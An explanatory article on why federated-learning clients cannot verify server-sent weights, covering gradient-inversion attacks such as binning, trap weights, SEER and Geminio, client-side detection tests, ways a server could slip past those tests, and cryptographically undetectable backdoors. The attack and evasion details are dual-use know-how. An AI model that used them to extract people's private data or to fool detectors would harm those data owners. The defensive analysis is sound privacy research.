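# Why clients in federated learning cannot easily verify the model they are sent

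## What a client receives and what it would need to verify

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its many owners. A central server sends a shared model to the owners' devices, and each device trains it briefly on its own data. The server then combines the results into an improved model and sends that out again. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for the QuickType keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. Hospitals also use it with medical records, and banks use it with payment data.

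Federated learning appeals for its privacy, because messages and records stay on the device and only the results of training leave it. But those results depend on the model the server sent. A dishonest server can alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that a device's reply contains some of its private data in recoverable form. The device has only the weights to go by when it decides whether to train the model or refuse. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for phones at 10 to 20 million weights.

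### One round of training

A client is a device or institution that trains the model on its own data. The server is the party that sends out the model, selects the clients and combines what they return, and the weights it sends out are the global model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round of training into five steps:

1. The server selects a cohort from the eligible clients. For phones, eligible usually means idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
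2. The cohort downloads the global model, together with a program that specifies how to train it.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and obtains an update.
4. The server collects the updates, or only their sum.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

In the simplest version the update is a gradient. Client i takes a batch of its own examples and computes G_i, which lists for each weight how fast the model's error on those examples rises as the weight rises. With M clients in the cohort, the server averages the gradients and takes a step against the average:

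G = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_M) / M

W(t+1) = W(t) − ηG

Here W(t) is the global model in round t, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Anyone who knew all the terms could check the update with one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. A client that takes part in two successive rounds knows W(t), W(t+1) and its own G_i, and can perhaps learn η. It does not know the other clients' gradients, which make up nearly all of G in a cohort of several thousand.

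Most deployed systems use federated averaging instead. To reduce communication, each client takes many training steps on its own data before returning the total change in the weights. The server may then pass the averaged change through its own optimiser. If that optimiser keeps state from earlier rounds, W(t+1) also depends on that state, which no client sees.

How many earlier models a client can keep depends on the setting. Cross-silo federated learning typically joins 2 to 100 institutions, by Avent and colleagues' estimate. They are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round and keep its files between rounds. Cross-device federated learning draws on as many as ten billion phones or sensors, of which a typical round uses 50 to 5,000, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. *Toward provably private learning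 from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model in Gboard that was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with a cohort of 6,500. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. A hospital can therefore archive past models to compare with the latest one, while a phone may have no earlier model.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

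A single client's update can reveal a lot about its data. Secure aggregation, one of two techniques for limiting this, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the cohort's updates. In one common construction, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, and the masks cancel in the sum. The protocol does not constrain the model that the clients train. It also assumes that enough of the cohort is honest and, as Avent and colleagues point out, that the server acts honestly while the clients exchange keys, because phones can communicate with one another only through the server.

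Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an output. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in the records of one client. A randomised training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether the client took part. To achieve this, a system clips each update to a maximum size c and then adds random noise.

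A client's protection from a server it distrusts depends on who adds the noise. Under central differential privacy, the server adds it after receiving the updates. This gives the best accuracy but no protection against a server that reads the updates first or leaves the noise out. Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²c², where σ sets the strength. The client then needs to trust nobody, but the model is much less accurate. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise. Each of the M clients adds noise with variance σ²c²/(M − 1), and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum, in which the small shares of noise add up. In a cohort of 100, a client's own noise has about a tenth of the standard deviation that local protection would require, so the client relies on the other clients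 to add the rest.

In Google's own deployments, much of this protection depends on trusting the server. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than thirty Gboard language models had formal differential privacy guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, assuming the server correctly adds the noise. Google had also tried distributed noise, which clients add themselves, for Android's text-selection feature, but the amount was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

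### Why a server would alter the weights

The leak that makes manipulation worthwhile comes from a few lines of calculus, which Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) set out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. Take one neuron in the first layer of a network. It multiplies the input x by its weights w and adds a bias b, so that its output is y = w·x + b. Write L for the model's error. By the chain rule,

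∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y and ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x.

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient. If a client returns both, the server can recover the client's input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient.

Suppose the input is x = (0.2, 0.7), two pixels of an image, and the bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradient is then −0.5 × (0.2, 0.7) = (−0.1, −0.35). The server receives both gradients and divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover (0.2, 0.7) exactly.

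Normally a client averages gradients over a batch of examples, which mixes the inputs together. If the batch contains a second input, (0.9, 0.1), with a bias gradient of −0.3, its weight gradient is (−0.27, −0.03). The averages are then −0.4 for the bias and (−0.185, −0.19) for the weights. Dividing the weight average by the bias average gives about (0.46, 0.48), a mixture that resembles neither input. With a hundred images in the batch, most neurons yield a blurred mixture of images.

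Averaging over a batch does not blur the inputs together when only one example activates the neuron. Many networks pass each neuron's output through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an example with a negative output contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. The server chooses the weights, so it can make this happen. With w = (−1, 0.5) and no bias, the first input gives −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15, and the second gives −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, which ReLU sets to zero. If the first input still produces a bias gradient of −0.5, the batch averages are −0.25 for the bias gradient and (−0.05, −0.175) for the weight gradient, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the first input, (0.2, 0.7). A server that does not know the data cannot target a particular image, but with a thousand neurons, each activated by a different narrow range of inputs,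 it can expect many of them to isolate a single example.

Some neurons isolate an example by accident even in an unaltered model. Using batches of 100 and a layer of 1,000 neurons, Boenisch and colleagues recovered about 22% of a batch of ImageNet photographs exactly with ordinary random weights and 46% with altered ones. The share rose from 6% to 54% for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and from 25% to 65% for film reviews. Federated averaging gave little protection in their fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, they recovered 58% of the data after one pass of local training and 62% after five. Longer local training did disrupt recovery in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Averaging across clients helped more. Averaging the gradients of 20 MNIST batches cut recovery from 54% to 2%, so a server that faces secure aggregation has to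 get round it before altered weights are of much use.

A server could also leave the weights unchanged and search for data that would reproduce the gradient it received. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) judged this approach unlikely to work for image classification and object detection in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even with a single image in the batch. This finding is reassuring about servers that only observe gradients, but it gives a dishonest server a reason to change the weights.

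### The dishonest server

The literature distinguishes a passive server, which follows the protocol and studies what it receives, from an active one. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) defines an active server as one that may modify weights and biases before distribution but still observes only the returned gradients. *No More Guessing* (2026) adds two conditions common in this literature: the server does not change the architecture, and clients apply the weights they receive without verifying them. The first condition is there because a client can see an extra layer in the program it downloads, whereas altering the weights changes only their numerical values.

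The most relevant adversary here comes from *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), a second paper by the same group, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues. It is an occasionally malicious server, which behaves honestly in most rounds and cheats in a few. The server controls the weights, selects the clients for each round, and admits new clients to the pool, including sybils, which are fake clients under its own control. The protocol already gives the server these powers, and the third has been used in practice, when Google researchers ran 189 such devices in Gboard's training for a study. Because the server cheats in only a few rounds, there is little to notice, and the honest rounds still produce the working model that everybody expects.

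The threat exists even if the company itself does not intend to spy on its users. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that a few colluding employees might be enough to carry out the attack, citing research which found that two or three people typically approve a change to a company's code. An intruder who took over the server would have the same powers.

A client can in principle inspect every message it receives in the rounds it joins, but in practice a phone's owner sees less. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2026 that device owners in Google's earlier system could, with substantial effort, examine the software on the phone to see whether it applied protections such as secure aggregation, but could not verify the logic on the server. Google has moved Gboard training from that system to one in which phones upload encrypted data to specialised server hardware and no longer compute gradients. Where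 clients still train a model that a server sends them, they still cannot verify the server's logic.

### The argument that a client cannot tell

Boenisch and colleagues (2021) considered how a client might protect itself. It could examine the weights, in one round or across several, or test how the model performs on the client's own data. They argued that a client with a single copy of the model cannot be certain whether the weights came from earlier training or from manipulation, because it knows neither how that training went nor what data went into it.

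A client with copies of the model from several rounds has to decide whether legitimate updates from other clients could have caused the change between two copies. The researchers thought this impossible too, even outside federated learning, where the whole training procedure may be open to view. Training involves random choices, and modern hardware does not always give the same answer to the same calculation, so two runs that should produce identical weights differ slightly. This difference is called the reproducibility error. The researchers wrote that it allows an attacker to assemble a batch of natural examples that produces any gradient the attacker wants, making altered weights look like the result of legitimate training. Finding such examples is called forging. Federated learning makes verification harder still because the client cannot see the other clients' data.

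The paper leaves implicit the step from reproducibility error to forging. A verifier that cannot expect exact agreement has to set a tolerance and accept anything within it. How closely an attacker can match a chosen gradient using natural examples is an empirical question, and "any" is a strong claim.

The version in the 2023 paper no longer mentions forging. It lists four obstacles: users have no insight into other users' data, updates depend on random sampling, some hardware is not deterministic, and large systems do not select every client in every round. A client in such a system sees the model only intermittently and cannot follow how it evolves. The paper also qualifies the earlier conclusion, saying that there is no foolproof way to tell manipulated weights from trained ones without changes to federated learning. The researchers suggest considering changes that would make detection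 easier.

The main obstacle is that a client cannot see the other clients' data, which alone prevents it from recomputing G on any equipment. Random sampling and erratic hardware matter only to a verifier that already has the data, and no client in ordinary federated learning does. A client that misses rounds also lacks the starting point, W(t). Perfectly deterministic hardware or an invitation to every round would therefore do little to help a client verify the model.

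This conclusion concerns only whether a client can be certain where the weights came from. It does not rule out a test that catches most manipulations and seldom rejects an unmanipulated model. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that these attacks are limited in practice and often detectable through basic monitoring. In the experiments in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), accuracy on the client's own data collapsed when the server substituted a manipulated model. If such results hold up against a careful attacker, they give a client good grounds to refuse some models, but the client still cannot tell from them where a normal-looking model came from.

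### Four things that "verify the model" can mean

According to *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, a client must trust that the server follows the protocol, that nobody designed the model to leak data, that the encryption keys are sound, that the other participants are genuine and numerous, and that the software does not bypass the protections. The keys and software are matters for an ordinary security audit. The other items concern the model and its training round, and they raise several different questions that discussions of verification tend to treat as one.

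One question for the client is whether the weights it receives are harmless, meaning that training on them would not expose its data. The answer depends on the weights, the training program and the client's own examples, all of which the client has, so it needs no information about anyone else. Even an honestly trained model can expose data. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on MNIST raised from 5% to 17% the share of images that a purely passive server could recover. The next-word model in the Gboard keyboard app can also expose what a user types without anyone tampering with its weights. Its last layer has one output, with its own bias, for each of 9,502 dictionary words, and the bias gradient is negative only for words that the user typed. Suliman and colleagues found in simulations that secure aggregation did little to hide those words as long as the layer kept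 its bias.

A client might also want to verify that honest training produced the weights, but it cannot do this from the weights alone. To check directly, it would need the previous global model, the other clients' updates, the learning rate and anything else the server applied, including any noise. Boenisch and colleagues' argument is about this kind of verification. A cryptographic proof might replace the missing information, but Avent and colleagues foresaw difficulty here too, because the statement a client would have to check involves other clients' inputs.

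A client can also try to verify that everyone in the round received the same weights, a property called consistency. This is much easier in principle, because two clients can compare short digital fingerprints of their models without knowing how the server made them. Consistency matters because a server can defeat secure aggregation by sending one client a different model from the rest. However, consistency does not show that the shared model is sound, because a server can send the same manipulated weights to every client.

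Last, the client would need to verify that the other participants are real. A client could receive honestly trained weights, identical to everyone else's, and still be exposed. If the other 99 members of its cohort are sybils that return zeros, secure aggregation gives the server a sum equal to the client's own update. Under distributed differential privacy, the only noise on that update is the client's own share, about a tenth of what it would have added had it trusted nobody.

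## Inspecting the weights of one received model

The easiest check for a client is to inspect the weights it has just downloaded. This requires no private data or earlier copy of the model, so even a phone that joins a single round can do it. The client does this before training, so if it rejects the model, it has sent the server nothing. It looks for patterns that honest training would almost never produce. Early attacks left many such patterns because their designers set the weights by hand, following a fixed procedure.

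### Added layers

In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input, dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient recovers the layer's input. That input is the original image only if the layer comes first in the network. Image models usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and have their fully connected layers near the end. Fowl and colleagues therefore designed an attack in 2022 that inserts two fully connected layers close to the input.

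An agreed architecture stops this attack without any special check. Wang and Li point out that the standard weight-loading functions in the machine learning toolkits PyTorch and TensorFlow load weights only into the layers that the client's own model defines. If the server's file contains another layer, the function reports an error or ignores that layer.

For this to work, the client must hold its own definition of the model. If the server sends the training program along with the weights, the client must compare the program with a version it already trusts. The agreed architecture may itself leak client data. Boenisch and colleagues note that the server normally chooses the architecture, so it can pick one that begins with a wide fully connected layer. Comparing the received model with the agreed design would then show nothing wrong.

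### Binning, paired rows and zeroed weights

Fowl and colleagues' added layers use binning, which a server can also apply to layers the model already has. The server picks one simple feature of the input, such as an image's average brightness, and makes every neuron in a layer compute it. All the rows of the weight matrix are then identical, and only the biases differ. Neuron r has the bias −q_r, where q_1 < q_2 < … < q_k are thresholds that divide a sample of similar data into bins of equal size. The neuron activates only for images whose average brightness is above q_r.

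Suppose three neurons have thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the batch holds one image of brightness 0.3 and another of 0.5. Both images activate the 0.2 neuron, but only the brighter one activates the 0.4 neuron. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's removes the brighter image and leaves the darker one, which the server recovers by division:

x = (∇w_r − ∇w_(r+1)) / (∇b_r − ∇b_(r+1))

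The brighter image cancels only if it contributes equally to both gradients. The server ensures this by giving the next layer uniform weights, which are another sign of tampering. In a convolutional network, the server recovers the features that entered the layer and needs a decoder to turn them back into a picture.

Wang and Li plotted a binning layer with 128 neurons and 3,072 inputs. Each input had the same weight in every neuron, and the biases fell steadily from one neuron to the next, except at the first. Anyone who looked at the plot would notice this pattern, but a gradient measure that other researchers had proposed for detecting such attacks stayed close to 0, below its alarm level of 1.

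Another method arranges the neurons in pairs, where one neuron's weights and bias are its partner's multiplied by a negative number. Their outputs before ReLU therefore have opposite signs, so at most one of the two can activate. Half of the rows in the weight matrix are then multiples of other rows. To recover pixels as well as features, the attack also replaces the convolutional filters with pairs in which one filter has only positive weights and the other has only negative weights.

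Wen and colleagues' attack, also from 2022, sets most of the weights in the final classification layer to zero so that one example dominates the batch's gradient. This leaves a large block of exact zeros, which a client can count. Boenisch and colleagues add that the attack needs many updates from the same client, and a phone that rarely joins training would not supply enough.

### Trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues designed their own manipulation, trap weights, to avoid such regular structure. The server randomly chooses half of the positions in each neuron's row of weights and fills them with negative numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It then scatters the absolute values of these numbers, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1, over the remaining positions.

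If the negative entries are −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, multiplying their magnitudes by s = 0.9 gives positive entries of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The row then sums to −0.1. An input whose features all equal 0.5 gives an output of −0.05, which ReLU sets to zero. The neuron can activate only if the input's larger features happen to be multiplied by the positive weights. Each row has its own random arrangement, so different neurons tend to isolate different examples.

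The ImageNet result given earlier, now several years old, used s = 0.99. The attack recovered 45.7% of images exactly, compared with 21.8% with random weights. Among the neurons that activated at all, the share that activated for exactly one image rose from 4.4% to 51.4%. With 3,000 neurons instead of 1,000, the attack recovered 57.9% of the images.

The attack depends on choosing the right factor s. At s = 0.98, only 4.3% of the neurons activated for any image, and recovery fell to 4.9%. At s = 0.995, nearly every neuron activated, usually for several images at once, and recovery was 5.5%. But a client cannot count on the server choosing s badly. Some images leak even when the weights have not been manipulated, and the researchers estimated that the gradients of five clients would yield enough ImageNet images to tune s. Tuning on images obtained this way gave the same value as tuning on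 a fresh batch.

#### Why they are hard to see

At s = 0.99, each positive weight is only 1% smaller than it would otherwise be, so a histogram of the layer's weights looks almost the same as one of ordinary random weights. Boenisch and colleagues found the difference negligible at 0.99 and at 0.95, the best setting for CIFAR-10. The difference was obvious at 0.7, the best setting for MNIST, whose images show digits on a background of zero-valued pixels.

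A rough calculation shows why large inputs let the server keep s close to 1. For a row of L weights with typical size a, and inputs whose features average m, the imbalance between negative and positive weights lowers the neuron's output by about (1 − s)·m·a·L/2. This offset grows in proportion to L, but the random variation it has to outweigh grows only with the square root of L. The server can therefore halve 1 − s when the input has four times as many features.

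Ordinary training also changes the distribution of weights. When the researchers trained a small network on MNIST from uniformly distributed starting weights, the weights spread out and came to resemble a normal distribution. A wide bell curve is therefore not evidence of trap weights. Training can also make negative weights outweigh positive ones, and a client cannot tell how large an imbalance to expect.

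A histogram is a weak test, but the published recipe leaves clearer traces. Within each row, the positive weights are exact copies of the negative ones multiplied by s. If a client sorts the two halves by size and divides one by the other, it will get the same ratio for every pair. The server can remove this trace by drawing the positive weights separately, but it cannot so easily remove the imbalance between negative and positive weights, because the attack depends on it. Under the published recipe every row has a negative sum, whereas about half the rows of a freshly initialised layer have a positive one. This gives a client a strong test if it knows it is in the first round, but it has no such baseline in later rounds.

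#### What the rest of the network gives away

The ImageNet attack also required changes that are much easier to find. The network began with convolutional layers, which Boenisch and colleagues had to turn into pass-through layers so that the image reached the first fully connected layer intact. A filter that only copies a pixel has one large entry and zeros everywhere else. For each filter in the first convolutional layer, Wang and Li's quick check divides the largest absolute entry by the sum of the others. A filter with nine equal entries scores 1/8, while a pure copying filter scores infinity.

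*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of pass-through layers. Many systems normalise images so that their values centre on zero, and the ReLU functions between the layers erase the negative ones. Centring also interferes with the trap itself, because the average input m is then zero and the imbalance in the weights no longer lowers the output. The server would have to use conspicuously negative biases instead.

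Trap weights are therefore hardest to find in a model that feeds many non-negative features straight into a fully connected layer. The closest case in the experiments was the film review classifier, where 62,500 values entered that layer. But the researchers had filled its embedding layer, the table that turns words into numbers, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A trained table normally has both positive and negative entries, so a client could have noticed the lack of negative ones too.

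### Four tests for a fully connected layer

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (November 2025), by Vincenzo Carletti and colleagues at the University of Salerno, presents an automatic check based on several of these traces. For each fully connected layer, the client takes the weight matrix W and the biases b_1 to b_n. W has one row for each of the n neurons, w_1 to w_n, and one column for each of the d inputs.

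Neuron diversity is the average distance between two rows:

D = [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖, summed over all i ≠ j

Binning makes it zero. Weight entropy measures how varied the weights are. The client sorts them into the intervals of a histogram and computes, from the share p_k in each interval,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

A layer that uses only a few distinct values has low entropy. The rank ratio measures how many rows are genuinely independent, meaning that no combination of the other rows produces them:

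R = rank(W) / min(n, d)

An ordinary trained layer should score close to 1. A binning layer with 128 neurons scores 1/128. A layer with paired rows scores at most 0.5 if it has no more neurons than inputs.

The last test looks at the biases. It raises an alarm if they are in strictly rising order, b_1 < b_2 < … < b_n, or if the gaps between neighbours are all nearly equal:

max |b_(i+1) − b_i − Δ| < τ_B

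Here Δ is the regular gap and τ_B a small tolerance. The client refuses to train if any one of the four tests fails. Carletti and colleagues give three sets of thresholds for the other tests:

| Refuse the model if | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity D is below | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight entropy H is below | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank ratio R is below | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

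On a data-centre graphics processor, the check took 0.16 seconds for ResNet18, a common image model, and 2.1 seconds for a smaller network with larger fully connected layers. A phone would need longer. The check works equally well in the first round, when no earlier model exists.

#### Detection rates and false alarms

The researchers simulated training with 10 clients over 200 rounds and with 100 clients over 100 rounds. The server sent altered weights to a fifth of the clients in a few chosen rounds and behaved honestly in the rest. The attacks included binning in the model's existing layers, paired rows, and two learned manipulations, in which an optimiser finds the weights. The researchers ran each of the 22 configurations ten times, and the clients detected every attack with the standard thresholds.

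False alarms were usually rare, but in the 10-client simulations of binning, the rate was 33.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. At the higher rate, a client would abandon about one in three honest rounds. Conservative thresholds cut these rates to 4.1% and 3.7%, and detection stayed close to 100%.

These figures combine the weight tests with two other sets of tests that use the client's own data and an earlier model, so they do not show how often the weight tests alone would succeed or raise a false alarm. Carletti and colleagues attribute the worst false alarms mainly to one of the other tests, which checks the model's error. Judging by their formulas, the weight tests almost certainly catch plain binning.

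The attacks did not include ordinary trap weights. Carletti and colleagues list these, along with zeroed classifiers and added layers, as manipulations that earlier work had already found detectable. But the evidence they cite for trap weights is the pass-through layers of a convolutional network, which a fully connected network does not need. A layer of trap weights should pass all four tests, because its rows differ from one another and are independent, their entropy is close to that of random weights, and their biases need no pattern.

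#### Details for an implementer

Anyone who builds these tests into a client should change some details. The ordering test, as printed, checks for rising biases, but the binning recipe in the same paper produces falling ones, so the client should test both directions. Many models start with all biases at zero, which makes the gaps between them perfectly regular, so the spacing test, applied literally, would reject a new model that no one has tampered with.

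A layer of paired rows can also pass the conservative rank threshold, which rejects only ratios below 0.5. Such a layer can score exactly 0.5, or as high as 1 if it has at least twice as many neurons as inputs. The tests cover only fully connected layers, so the client needs a separate check for copying filters.

### A server that knows the tests

Attacks published since then do not always try to evade such tests. In *No More Guessing* (April 2026), Diana and colleagues attack tables of numerical records, where a server cannot tell by eye whether it has recovered a real record or a mixture of several. In their attack, all the neurons in the first layer have the same weights and differ only in their biases. Each pair of neighbouring biases marks out a slice of the data, and the server divides the slices that contain records more finely each round.

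The advance is a test for whether a slice contains a single record. The server changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes to the gradient. If every new slice contains one record, the server can reproduce the old, wider slice's signal by rescaling the new signals and adding them. If two records still share a slice, their relative contributions have changed and, with probability 1, no rescaling will work. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of a client's census data in 11 rounds, compared with 20 for an earlier attack of the same kind.

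A client that ran the Carletti tests would refuse this model in the first round because its rows are identical and its initial biases are evenly spaced in increasing order. For classification tasks, the attack also reduces the last layer to a single independent row, which the rank test would catch. Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not verify the weights, so failing these tests does not contradict their claims. To disguise the model, they suggest giving the later layers, which have only positive weights in the experiments, weights of both signs and biases that keep each neuron permanently on or off. They do not report testing this against a detector.

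In March 2026, Gong and colleagues published another attack that keeps the agreed architecture. It sets graded biases in a fully connected layer deep inside the model, recovers the features that entered the layer, and reconstructs the input from them. The reconstruction works because images, sound and text can be described with relatively few numbers. The attack needs no pass-through filters, so a client that looks only for those would miss it, but the client could still inspect the biases.

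A server could easily pass the published tests. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the server can avoid detection by the ordering test by shuffling them, along with their biases and outgoing connections. It can also add a little noise to identical rows. In a layer with 3,072 inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00002 typically separates two such rows by about 0.0016, which is above the standard threshold of 0.001. The noise also makes the rows linearly independent, although software that ignores very small differences may still report a low rank.

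Adding noise as a disguise barely weakens the server's attack. The noise shifts each neuron's threshold slightly, which matters only for inputs very close to that threshold. The subtraction that isolates an example depends on the next layer's weights, which the noise does not change.

The client can respond with more robust tests by sorting the biases before it examines the gaps and by comparing the directions of the rows instead of the distances between them. Nearly identical rows point the same way whatever the size of their weights, and paired rows point in opposite directions. The server would need to add noise about as large as the weights to defeat a test of direction. That much noise blurs the boundaries between bins, so the server recovers fewer examples.

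Wang and Li's argument that an attack cannot be both highly effective and well hidden is partly right for binning. It is less convincing for trap weights in a fully connected network, where the server needs neither similar rows nor graded biases. Learned manipulations follow no recipe, and a client has a better chance of noticing them from how the model performs.

### Undetectable backdoors

Better tests will detect more methods of planting backdoors, but cryptography limits what inspecting weights can achieve in general. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm returns an accurate model with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly.

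The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has a weaker form, in which the algorithm can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and a stronger form, in which it also sees all the weights.

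The weaker form is possible for any model if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. The firm adds a component that checks the input for a hidden, valid digital signature and changes the model's answer when it finds one. Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. A client that reads the weights might still find the added component, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

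For weight inspection the stronger form matters more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) )

An honest trainer draws each vector g_i from a normal distribution and each b_i uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves them fixed and trains only the weights w_i. The dishonest trainer draws g_i and b_i from a different distribution with a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision.

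To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient test for these backdoors would therefore also provide an efficient way to solve the lattice problem, whose difficulty underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The researchers give a similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which assumes that a different problem is hard.

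The result holds even if the tester has the training data and the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on it, because the trainer altered only its source of random numbers. A proof that the server ran the right program on the right data would not rule out such a backdoor. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, for example by showing that the server used ones supplied by the client.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later narrowed the threat from attackers who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a hidden trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The result concerns reconstructing a rule, not noticing that one exists. It also excludes attackers who tamper with the randomness or write directly into the weights,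 and a federated server can do both.

Neither result directly covers weights designed to steal data. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors change a model's answers but do not make its gradients reveal more about the training data. Their strongest proofs concern networks whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values, whereas federated clients usually train every layer. The researchers leave open whether those backdoors would survive further training. They do show how to rewrite any network so that further training never changes it, but the method makes every gradient zero. A client that trained such a network would return an update of zeros, from which the server could learn nothing.

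If a server's weights were undetectable, meaning indistinguishable from honest ones, they could leak extra data only if the server held a secret for decoding the updates. If the server instead used a method that anyone can apply, such as dividing gradients, a tester could apply the same method to sample data and count the recovered examples. A higher count than for honest models would reveal the difference.

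Some learned manipulations use a secret decoder, but Goldwasser and colleagues' proof does not extend to them. Trap weights use no secret, so a client that cannot recognise them by inspecting the weights can still compute a gradient on its own examples, perform the same division the server would, and count how many of those examples it recovers.

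## Testing the received model on the client's own data

If a client can recover its own examples by dividing its gradients, it has good reason to refuse the model, whether or not the server meant harm. But this test misses attacks in which the server decodes the update using something the client does not have.

### Weights trained for extraction

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe an attack of this kind called SEER. The server first picks a secret property that usually only one image in a batch has, such as being the brightest. It then uses its own sample data to train three things together: the weights it will send out, a disaggregator d that filters the returned gradient, and a reconstructor r that turns the result into an image. The disaggregator is linear, so filtering a sum of gradients gives the same result as filtering each one and adding:

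d(g_1 + … + g_B) = d(g_1) + … + d(g_B)

Training pushes the filtered gradient towards zero for every image without the property. If x* is the image with the property and g* its gradient, the server minimises

‖r(d(g*)) − x*‖² + α · Σ ‖d(g_i)‖²

where the sum covers the other images and α sets the balance between the two goals.

Suppose three images have the gradients (4, 2), (−6, −3) and (1, 3), and the secret filter is d(a, b) = a − 2b. The filter gives 0 for the first two images and −5 for the third. The client returns the sum, (−1, 2), for which the filter also gives −5. The server has isolated the third image, although that image's gradient was the smallest of the three. A client that does not know the filter sees nothing odd about the gradients.

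With ResNet18, SEER recovered a close copy of one image from 94% of CIFAR-10 batches of 128 and 88% of batches of 512. On ImageNet, it did so for 82% of batches of 64. When secure aggregation combined the updates of four or eight clients, it still recovered an image in 41% to 53% of attempts that targeted bright images. The server needs little knowledge of the clients' data. Training on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images was enough for an 81% success rate, and a version trained on all of CIFAR-10 recovered an image from 98% of batches of skin-lesion photographs. The main requirement is computing time, up to a week on one data-centre graphics processor for CIFAR and two weeks for ImageNet.

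A later attack, *Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), lets the server describe the images it wants. The server trains the weights it sends out with the help of a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The training lowers the loss (the model's error on a single example) for pictures that do not match a query such as "any weapon?" and leaves it high for pictures that do. Examples with a high loss tend to produce large gradients, so the matching pictures dominate the client's update. The server then searches for images that would reproduce that update. Such a search normally fails on a large batch, but here it has to account for only a few pictures.

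Shan and colleagues prepared the weights for a new query in less than eight minutes. With batches of 256, the attack recovered about 65% of the images that matched the query, and about 66% of the images it recovered were matches. The researchers measured recovery by proxy, counting an image as recovered if its gradient in the last layer pointed in nearly the same direction as the batch average. They reconstructed actual pictures in a smaller set of examples, including pictures of a handgun, a rifle and a knife from one batch of 64.

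Neither attack leaves the regular patterns that a client would look for when inspecting the weights. The largest weight in a Geminio model was 1.64, compared with 0.35 in a clean model and 2,773 under Wen and colleagues' attack on the final layer.

### When one example dominates the gradient

Garov and colleagues also proposed a test for attacks that make one example drown out the rest. They call it the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR. For each fully connected or convolutional layer W, the client computes the gradient of every example in its batch separately and takes its length, n_i(W). The measure is the longest gradient divided by the sum of all the others, in whichever layer gives the highest result:

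D-SNR = max over W of [ max_i n_i(W) / ( Σ_i n_i(W) − max_i n_i(W) ) ]

In a batch of 64 examples with equally long gradients, the ratio is 1/63. If one gradient has length 9 and the lengths of the others add up to 1, the ratio is 9. A value above 1 means that one example contributes more than all the others combined, and Wang and Li treat it as an alarm.

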